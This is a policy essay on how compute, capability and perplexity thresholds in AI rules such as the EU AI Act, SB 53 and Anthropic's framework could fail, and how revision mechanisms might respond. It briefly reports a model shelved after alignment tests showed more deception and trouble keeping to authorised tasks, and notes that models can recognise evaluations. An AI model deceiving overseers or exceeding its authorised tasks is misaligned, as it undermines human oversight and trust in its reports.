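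A test can stop telling models apart very quickly. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of the hardest mathematics problems Epoch AI could assemble. When it launched in July 2025, the best model scored about 5 percent. In September 2026, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. Tier 4 measures mathematical ability, not danger, but a safety test can also go from one that almost every model fails to one that almost every model passes, and it tells models apart only in between. For Tier 4, that period lasted fourteen months, barely longer than the year between the reviews that California requires of company frameworks. Tests are also less informative when models recognise them, as Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges.

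In February, Anthropic (2026) wrote that confidently ruling out that a model had reached its research tier was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It had already decided not to rely on those judgements alone, and published a report on the risk of sabotage for each new leading model. In August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released.

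For the strongest models, the first premise has largely failed. The rules were written to allow for this, so OpenAI did not need proof that Astra was dangerous before treating it with more caution. But Critical is OpenAI's highest tier, which creates a problem once a model is placed there: the framework has no further level to separate a model that might barely qualify from one that is far beyond the threshold.

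### Time to prepare

OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra on the night of 6 August, after a few days of tests, and published it the next day. That was commendably fast, but it also shows how little warning the tests gave. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026) that both models, with their safeguards switched off, had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The institute thought this supported the Critical rating. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded, and until April no model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended network.

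Anthropic reached its research tier in a more confusing way. The company was about to sell shares to the public, so it had to describe its risks to investors. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared successive versions of the prospectus. In the first, dated 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later it added that this had already occurred, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November it judged that its newest released model did not meet the threshold. The next day it announced that the company had met it, based on what it expected from future models. Both statements can be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about the direction of the company's research.

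The date is also in dispute. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated from the company's private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, against a threshold of 2. In Anthropic's worked example, those factors correspond to gains of 76-fold and 81-fold, a difference nobody could measure with confidence. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the July models had not crossed the threshold.

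Letting a company act on expectations is sensible because benchmark results come out long after the research behind them. But the tier then depends on a forecast, as the energy and budget laws did, and this forecast is private. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic wanted to avoid helping other developers speed up, which is a respectable reason, but the redactions leave the public unable to check how good the forecast was.

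Anthropic writes that automated AI research could by itself make all the other dangers on its list develop very quickly. A company that had prepared for the tiers one at a time might then have to face several at once.

### Whether the safeguards exist

If a model is rated Critical, OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Altman and Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, later wrote that it had paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September, and that this had seriously hurt its competitive position. That month OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026), the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, with more deception and more trouble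 keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on 30 November that Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security can keep up.

These decisions are evidence that following voluntary rules can disadvantage a company. They also mean that the models were ready before their safeguards were. The tiers were only partly responsible for these decisions. OpenAI's tiers describe how much harm a model could do, but the fault in GPT-6.1 Astra was in how it behaved, and the company caught it with a different kind of test.

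Some safeguards for the highest tiers are still research projects. At its research tier, Anthropic wants security that could hold off the world's best-resourced attackers, and it has started "moonshot" projects to find out how to achieve that. It also plans to log all critical AI development inside the company and have AI search the logs for threats, including threats from other AI systems. Anthropic reached this tier in November 2026 with part of that work unfinished. In 2023, a developer could reasonably assume that it would know how to protect a model by the time the model needed protecting.

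### A limit based on perplexity

On 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed that developers agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would pass each limit only after showing that its safeguards were adequate. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that the measure they suggested came from Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. In effect, the whole industry would share a set of tiers based on one measurement instead of many tests.

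The measurement is perplexity, which expresses a model's prediction loss as a number of choices. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as about a coin toss. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) puts GPT-3.5's loss at about 0.99, a perplexity of 2.7. By the time OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics, the loss was about 0.76, a perplexity of 2.1.

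Perplexity has several advantages over a test like FrontierMath. It changes smoothly instead of jumping from uninformative scores to full marks, and a developer can measure it before the later stages of training. It also reflects gains in efficiency, which a compute threshold does not.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December and published his own company's figures. He called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pre-training. But he argued that a limit based on loss would miss much of what makes models capable, because loss leaves out reinforcement learning. On Anthropic's internal capability index, o1 scores 15.5 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss.

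Kaplan also argued that the measure is easy to game. Each company tests its models on its own private code, so figures cannot be compared between companies. To stay within a limit, a company could pick a sample that its models predict unusually poorly. Finally, he argued that a cap on pre-training would lead developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". Buyers responded similarly to the supercomputer limits, by building clusters.

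Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much progress would continue under such a cap. Among open-weight reasoning models whose base models had the same perplexity, capability scores still rose 52 percent as fast as the best open-weight scores did (95 percent confidence interval 35 to 75 percent). A cap would at most roughly halve the pace of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether the same would hold for the leading companies, but if it did, their reasoning models, which have gained about 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, would still gain about 7. Companies under a cap would shift their effort to whatever it did not cover, so the slowdown could be smaller.

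Kaplan's objections are strong against using perplexity as the only limit but much weaker against using it as one of several, and Pachocki had suggested combining it with other measurements. The harder question is who would check the figures. According to The Rupture Brief, neither of OpenAI's essays provides for an outside verifier, while Kaplan wants evaluators to work inside the companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic, which he leads, has begun doing this. He wants a law to require it, along with speed limits to stop AI from taking over its own improvement entirely.

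Under a limit on the pace of AI development, companies would not have to decide in advance which level of ability is dangerous. They would instead have to decide how fast development can go before people can no longer oversee it, and they would still need a measure of progress that rivals accept. Anthropic plans to publish its own policy on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

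## Review designs tested against four possible reversals

Any limit on the compute, abilities or pace of AI depends on a forecast, and people who write about AI policy disagree about how to prepare for that forecast being wrong. Some would rely mostly on judges. Others would regulate companies instead of models, schedule research and revision in advance, or keep compute thresholds but update them often.

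### Courts, companies, schedules or a better count

Dickinson and Frazier (2025), in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, prefer the common law, which judges build up case by case. Courts already ask whether a product was defectively designed or whether someone was negligent, and they can ask the same about an AI system that causes an accident. Lawsuits also bring out facts that legislators could not have known in advance. If legislators insist on a statute, Dickinson and Frazier want it to expire unless its supporters can show that it works. They also want a "sunrise clause", which delays a law until certain conditions exist, such as an agency with the skill to enforce it, and a compulsory review with set rules for who conducts it, what they measure, and what happens afterward. They doubt that American legislators will do any of this, because elections reward visible action.

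The common law would still work well if compute stopped indicating danger, because it doesn't rely on compute. A court also corrected the old email rule. But courts mostly act after someone has been harmed, and a damages award is little use after a catastrophe that bankrupts the developer. Dickinson and Frazier allow for temporary statutes where truly new, systemic risks emerge. This is a large exception, because those are the risks that laws on frontier models address.

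Laws with sunrise clauses may also never take effect. In Britain, many sections of acts have never come into force because no minister has activated them, according to the Westminster Foundation for Democracy (2022). An entire 1928 act to fix the date of Easter is still not in force. The same could happen to an AI law with a sunrise clause but no deadline.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating the developer. Its sample rule covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect the leading companies and their budgets to change more slowly than the models do. The rule would also address dangers that don't come from any one model, such as a company failing to protect a valuable algorithm from theft.

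They also show that training compute is becoming hard to count. Should a developer count a failed run? If a model keeps learning after release, is all of its use training? If a regulated model invents a better design, do the rules also cover a small model that uses it? Legislators could answer these questions, but different states would probably do so differently. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't want to use dangerous abilities as the trigger either, since a developer could then avoid regulation by not looking for them. A company might try to divide its spending among subsidiaries, but banking regulators already have tests for firms under common control.

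A third group would plan the revision itself. In *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) looked for American programmes that had committed in advance to re-examining a rule and also made a systematic effort to gather new evidence for the review. Only five of 32 reported schemes qualified. Six others promised regular reviews, but nobody could confirm that any had taken place. Some agencies changed rules without studying their effects. The highway safety agency studied the effects of its rules but apparently did not use the studies to change them.

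The best example was the EPA's review of its main air pollution standards, which it must carry out every five years. Its standard for soot and dust first covered all particles suspended in the air, then only those smaller than 10 micrometres, and later those smaller than 2.5, because studies had linked the smaller ones most strongly with illness. The reviews changed what the standard measured as well as the limit it set, which is rare among the cases in this report. Congress had also funded a ten-year research programme timed to inform the reviews. The EPA often missed the five-year deadline, as it did with the reset rule for fuels, and began some reviews only after lawsuits.

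In all five programmes, one group assesses the evidence and another changes the rule. The National Transportation Safety Board, for example, investigates air crashes but cannot change aviation rules. It has made more than 10,000 recommendations across all forms of transport, and the authorities have adopted over 80 percent of them.

Finally, some people would keep compute as a filter but maintain it better. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting abandoned branches of a training run and the teacher models used in distillation, so that developers cannot stay under a threshold by leaving part of the work out of the count. Barnett describes a much stricter approach, an international agreement to ban training above a threshold. Governments would have to lower the threshold as methods improved, so the agreement would also restrict research that makes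 training more efficient. Without such restrictions, a single consumer chip might eventually be enough to train a dangerous model.

### What expiry dates and compulsory reviews have achieved

Evidence on sunset clauses is mixed. *Effectiveness of sunset legislation and review clauses* (Wegrich, Shergold and colleagues, 2005) studied nine countries and the EU and found that such clauses had done little to reduce the burden of regulation. An expiry date is meant to make a rule's supporters justify it, but in practice it warns the agencies and interest groups that wanted the rule, and they are usually better organised than the people who would like it to lapse. But this study was about reducing regulation, and a rule that survives review may still have improved, as the internet tax ban did in 2004.

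Since 2003, Australia's national regulations have expired after about ten years unless the government remakes them. *Is ‘Sunsetting’ Limping Off into the Sunset?* reports that an official review in 2017 counted 2,024 regulations that had come up for expiry. The government let 413 lapse, repealed 340 and replaced 462, about 60 percent of the total. Many of the 753 that lapsed or were repealed would probably still be in force without the deadline.

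The deadline worked less well for important rules. Ministers exempted all of the migration regulations, which set the conditions of millions of visas, arguing that remaking them would be expensive. They later exempted the corporations regulations, arguing that letting them expire would create commercial uncertainty. In 2017 another minister renewed a 200-page code on safety at sea, unchanged, about a week before it was due to lapse. Argument found that many agencies treated the deadline this way, although the copyright regulations went through a proper consultation.

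American states have tried sunset laws since 1976, and five had repealed theirs by 2010, according to the Mercatus Center. Quandt reports that states adopting such laws had incomes per person about 27 percent higher within ten years. That is too large to be a believable effect of reviewing agencies, and the estimate is much smaller without the poorly matched states. Tennessee, where a regulation expires within a year unless the legislature renews it, may be more useful evidence. Its income per person rose by about $3,000 relative to a statistical comparison, according to the Cicero Institute's *Do Sunset Laws Actually Work?*. Results for other states with expiring rules were inconclusive, and higher income doesn't show that Tennessee's rules rest on better forecasts.

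Compulsory reviews appear to have a poor record. GAO's *Reexamining Regulations* (2007) found that nine federal agencies completed more than 1,300 reviews of existing rules from 2001 to 2006. Reviews required by a law or presidential order most often led to no change, and agencies acted more often after reviews they had chosen to do. The comparison is a little unfair, because officials tend to choose rules they already suspect are faulty. Some agencies also avoided compulsory reviews. One law requires a review of rules that significantly affect small businesses, and the Congressional Research Service's *Reexamining Rules* describes agencies that avoided it by arguing that the burden came from the underlying statute, not from their rule.

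Results had improved by 2014, when a second GAO report, also called *Reexamining Regulations*, found that almost all completed reviews had led to changes or other action. By then President Obama had told agencies to draw up their own review plans. A duty to review therefore seems to work better when the reviewer has some choice about what to review, but these reports don't separate the effect of that choice from the effects of other changes between 2007 and 2014.

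### How the ozone treaty changes its own numbers

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and it has one of the most successful revision procedures in any field. It originally required wealthy countries to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 its members agreed to end that use by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. They did this through "adjustments", which work as follows:

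1. Expert panels assess the science, the technology and the costs at least every four years.
2. Members receive any proposed adjustment at least six months before the meeting that will vote on it.
3. They try to reach consensus. If they cannot, a two-thirds majority is enough, under the text of the *Montreal Protocol*.
4. The decision binds every member, including those that voted against it. It normally takes effect six months after official notice, as *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol* records.

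One set of adjustments, adopted on 7 December 1995, took effect on 5 August 1996, according to the United Nations' *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1996). Including the six months' notice before the meeting, it took at least fourteen months to go from proposal to effect.

An adjustment can change how much of a listed chemical countries may make or use, and the official estimate of how strongly that chemical destroys ozone. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. An amendment adding bromochloromethane was agreed in 1999 and came into force in 2002, according to UNEP's *Handbook for the International Treaties for the Protection of the Ozone Layer*.

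The treaty's members also had to change how it measured harm. Manufacturers replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons, which don't damage the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. The treaty rated chemicals by the damage they did to ozone, so the replacements counted as harmless. In 2016 the members agreed an amendment that covered hydrofluorocarbons and rated them by their effect on the climate. The text published by InforMEA shows that the amendment also let future adjustments change the new ratings, so members can update them through the fast procedure, even though introducing them required the slow one.

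The treaty probably worked so well partly because inspectors could count the chemicals leaving a small number of factories, and manufacturers had substitutes to sell. The panels also reported on a schedule, so nobody had to prove that a review was necessary before starting one. The major adjustments were mostly responses to drift, since most of them made the cuts faster, and the adjustment procedure has never been tested by a finding that the world needed more CFCs.

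The EU can change its compute threshold about as fast once the procedure starts, but no scheduled assessment triggers the procedure. AI also has no obvious equivalent of the substitute chemicals, which gave industry a reason to accept the cuts.

### If dangerous ability becomes cheap to train

Each of the next four subsections supposes a different reversal and applies it to the EU AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the example of a company framework. None of these rules has fully faced such a reversal, so the results are inferences from their wording and from what similar provisions have done elsewhere.

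Suppose that the ability to help an amateur make a biological weapon first appears in a model trained with 10^26 FLOP. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, another developer could reach the same ability with 10^25 FLOP after about two years and 10^24 after about four. If it falls sixteenfold a year, each tenfold drop takes ten months. After this reversal, a small training run would no longer be evidence that a model is safe.

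The European Commission could lower its threshold to 10^24 by delegated act, but that would bring in many harmless models whose developers have little money to comply. It would be better to designate individual models, which the Commission can do without a new law. This may be legally difficult, however, because the act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, as the Center for Data Innovation points out, and a dangerous model could still be years behind the best. The Commission would probably have to argue that the model's impact was equivalent, which is a less certain route, and it would have to know that the model existed.

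California and New York would do worse, because their heavier duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Lowering the compute threshold would not extend those duties to a start-up, so the legislatures would have to change the revenue test as well. A California bill normally takes effect the following January, unless two-thirds of each house votes to make it effective immediately.

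Anthropic's tiers are not based on compute, so even a small Anthropic model would need safeguards as soon as it reached the relevant tier. But the company cannot impose its policy on anyone else, and it would have less reason to keep its own safeguards if people could download an equally dangerous model elsewhere.

Revising a threshold would not help much if the ability became cheap enough. One of the three premises in Goodman's test for supercomputer controls was that governments could control who got the machines, and they would not be able to control who got an ability that cheap. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that for dangerous models behind the frontier "we do not have any very good answer". They suggest investing heavily in protecting essential services from attack, partly using the best AI models. Governments might also restrict who may possess powerful models, but Ball and Ramakrishnan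 think this would seriously threaten personal liberty and might not work without other countries' help.

### If harmless models fill the regulated class

In this case, thousands of ordinary products use as much compute as today's frontier models, and nearly all of them are safe. The main problem would be that safe models take up the regulator's attention. Suppose 165 models are above the EU threshold, the number forecast for the end of 2028, and eight of them are dangerous. A regulator with enough staff to examine 20 models thoroughly, and no way to tell which to choose, would find about one of the eight.

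The EU could raise its threshold by delegated act, which would work if the dangerous models were still those with the most compute. If dangerous and harmless models used similar amounts, no compute threshold would separate them, and the Commission would have to rely on benchmarks or other indicators, which it can also add by delegated act. Developers could try to rebut the presumption one model at a time, but that would take up the same staff.

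The American states are better prepared for this reversal than for the last one. Their revenue test limits the heavier duties to large companies, no matter how many models cross 10^26 FLOP. A large company's harmless models would still be covered, but one safety plan can apply to many models. Ball and Ramakrishnan's test of $1 billion in AI research spending would have a similar effect. It could also go out of date if ordinary companies began to spend that much, though probably more slowly than a compute threshold would.

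Anthropic's policy would need no amendment, because a model stays below the tiers if tests show it is harmless. But if a test could no longer distinguish harmless models from dangerous ones, harmless models would come under heavy safeguards, because the policy counts unclear results as reaching the tier.

### If ability comes from inference and groups of agents

Training compute would be a much weaker indicator of what AI can do if developers got most of their gains by running a model for longer or running many copies together. Large pre-training runs would then give regulators less warning of new abilities, as Caputo (2025) argues. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether hundreds of small models working in parallel are less dangerous than one large model just because each took less compute to train.

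The Commission could respond by adding inference compute to its criteria for designation, which already include autonomy and the use of tools. But designation applies to a model and places duties on its developer. If a trading firm runs 10,000 copies of a model that is harmless alone, and the danger comes from how the firm has organised them, the developer may know nothing about it. A delegated act could not easily make the firm the regulated party, so the EU would probably need new legislation.

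Officials in California and New York could point out the problem in their yearly reports, but the legislatures would still have to rewrite a definition that starts from training compute. SB 53 delays the problem by counting compute used for reinforcement learning, but it doesn't count the compute customers use after training.

Regulating the developer would not fully solve this either. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample rule counts money spent to "develop or train" models, so a company that developed none but spent billions running downloaded ones would not be covered. Legislators could add a second test for spending on inference, but they would then have to avoid covering every large bank and hospital that uses AI heavily.

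Anthropic can test its models in teams, change a tier as soon as its board approves, and watch for misuse of its service. It has no such control over models that people run on their own machines. Barnett notes that governments may have an advantage if dangerous results take a great deal of inference, because only large clusters could then produce them, and a government might already be monitoring those clusters.

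### If governments come to fear slow adoption

The last reversal is a change of goal. Suppose that criminals everywhere have capable AI, and hospitals and water companies cannot defend themselves because they have been slow to install it. Governments might then decide that slow adoption was a bigger danger than fast development. In late 2026 most political pressure is in the other direction, but that could change, just as a glut of gas arrived that few people in 1977 had expected.

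Changing the threshold would do little here, because relieving a developer of a duty does not make a hospital adopt its software. The Commission could raise the EU threshold, but that power is meant to reflect the state of the art, not to speed up adoption. The EU's legislators would have to make any other changes, and their postponement of the high-risk rules in 2026 suggests that they can act fairly quickly when businesses complain. California and New York would have to pass ordinary bills.

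A sunset clause would help most in this case because it would force a vote on whether the old goal still made sense. A trigger could suspend some duties if adoption fell below a stated level, but it would need a more carefully chosen measure than the one in the debt trigger that the Senate rejected in 2001.

Leaving these laws unchanged would probably do little harm. Publishing a safety plan and reporting serious incidents are inexpensive for a large company and do not stop a hospital from buying its product. A law that required official approval before every release, as the MONITOR bill would for advanced models, could do much more harm in this situation.

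Anthropic would have a commercial reason to respond quickly and could loosen its safeguards the same day. That speed would be useful if the reversal were real, but a company that wants more customers may be too ready to believe it is. According to *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group ARI, each of the three leading developers has weakened or worked around its own safety commitments over the past two years, with no outside standard to stop it.

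### The results side by side

The first three rows below describe each rule's general provisions for revision. The other four are judgements about how far they would help.

| | EU AI Act | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Anthropic's policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Commission | Legislature, with yearly advice | Legislature | Chief executive and board |
| How soon | No date to start; then usually three to six months | Usually the January after a bill passes | No date | At once |
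| Can the measure change? | Partly: the Commission can add indicators | Yes, by a new law | Yes, by a new law | Yes |
| Dangerous ability becomes cheap | Partly: designation, one model at a time | Poorly: the revenue test exempts small developers | Poorly, for the same reason | Only for its own models |
| Harmless models fill the class | Well, if the dangerous models still use the most compute | Fairly well: the revenue test limits the number of companies | Fairly well, for the same reason | Well, while tests can show that a model is safe |
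| Ability comes from inference and agents | Partly: new criteria, but duties fall on the model's developer | Poorly until there is a new law | Poorly until there is a new law | Only for its own models |
| Governments fear slow adoption | Partly: a higher threshold, then new legislation | Only by a new law | Only by a new law | Quickly, but with no outside check |

The EU act does best among the three laws because the Commission can designate a model without relying on compute. An American agency would need an explicit grant of the same power. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that American courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, and that they expect Congress to authorise major decisions clearly. If Congress wanted a regulator to be able to replace training compute with another measure, it would be wise to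 say so in the statute.

The American government may already be using a more flexible method. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* reports that the Trump administration regularly prevents releases of frontier models on criteria it has not specified. Officials could respond to any of the four reversals the same week, since they have no written measure to amend. But developers cannot prepare for criteria they have not seen, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials have noticed a reversal or are acting on preference.

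### The cost to planning

Frequent revision makes it hard for companies to plan. McCray and colleagues speculate that many firms would rather have a poor rule than a changing one, which may be why so few campaign for regular reviews. Triolo's *Rethinking the "Small Yard, High Fence" Framework* describes how Nvidia redesigned its AI chips twice to comply with changing American export limits. In April 2025 the government began to require licences for the second redesign too.

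Triolo nevertheless wants the thresholds updated regularly, with a permanent body of technical advisers. The complaint is mainly about unexpected changes. The Mercatus Center's *A Sensible Sunset Review Process for Kansas* argues that scheduled reviews tend to run smoothly and create little uncertainty. But the paper is advocating such reviews, and its argument is easier to accept for routine state regulations than for AI.

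A fixed date and a notice period, as in the ozone treaty, would remove much of the surprise. A regulator could also apply a new threshold only to training runs that start after the announcement. Both measures would delay the new threshold's effect, so it would need a margin for improvements in training methods. In the meantime, a regulator with the power to designate individual models could cover urgent cases.

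### Who would control the revisions

Regulators who can revise a rule can also weaken it. *Regulatory Reform Results and Challenges* recounts that America's early regulators of railways and airlines seemed to fall under the influence of the industries they supervised, and kept prices higher than necessary. AI companies have an additional advantage because they hold most of the evidence. When officials raised the supercomputer limit in 2002, they relied on a computer industry forecast that proved premature.

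This risk is greatest where the industry writes the rules. The Cato Institute cites the body that supervises American stockbrokers as an example of regulation that keeps pace with an industry and uses its expertise. Lawfare reports that the executive branch is considering a similar organisation for AI. All frontier developers would have to obey its rules, and they could appeal to a government supervisor and then to a federal court. Lawfare argues that careful design can keep one independent. Such a body would probably revise rules faster than Congress, but the experts who understood a threshold best would often work for companies that wanted it changed.

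The air-quality and air-safety programmes suggest a partial protection. If independent scientists publish their assessment before officials decide, outsiders can at least see when the decision departs from the evidence. This works less well if the scientists depend on developers for access to models. Refusing to allow revision isn't a safe alternative, because the employers in Hacker's pensions example benefited from a rule that nobody could change.

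### When protection expires

An expiry date can remove a rule just when people need it. Suppose an AI safety law lapses in January 2030 because the legislature is deadlocked, and a much more dangerous model appears in February. Developers who disliked the law would only have needed to delay the renewal vote. Congress could repair a lapse in its ban on internet taxes by renewing the ban retroactively, but renewing an AI safety law retroactively would not recover model weights stolen during the lapse.

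Some protection would survive for a while. *After the sunset* shows that a temporary law can affect behaviour even after it expires. A developer that has built a secure data centre will probably keep using it, but might stop reporting serious incidents the day after the law ends.

Legislators can reduce the danger by requiring the review well before the expiry date. Australia did this with a law on sharing government data. The reviewers advised against letting the law lapse and called for significant amendments, according to the law firm Holding Redlich. The government can still ignore the advice, but it has time to act on it. Australia's general system for regulations also lets agencies ask to postpone an expiry date. If the request fails, they must remake the regulation urgently, according to the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Sunsetting of legislative instruments* (2025).

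Another option is to let the threshold expire while the duty stays in force. A law might set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP for two years, after which it would fall to 10^25 unless the regulator published a different figure with reasons. Inaction would then make the rule stricter, which would give developers a motive to demand a review. This default works well if dangerous capabilities need less and less compute. It works badly if the rule already covers many harmless models, because each missed deadline would bring in more of them. Drafters would still have to decide whether it is worse to miss dangerous models or to regulate harmless ones.
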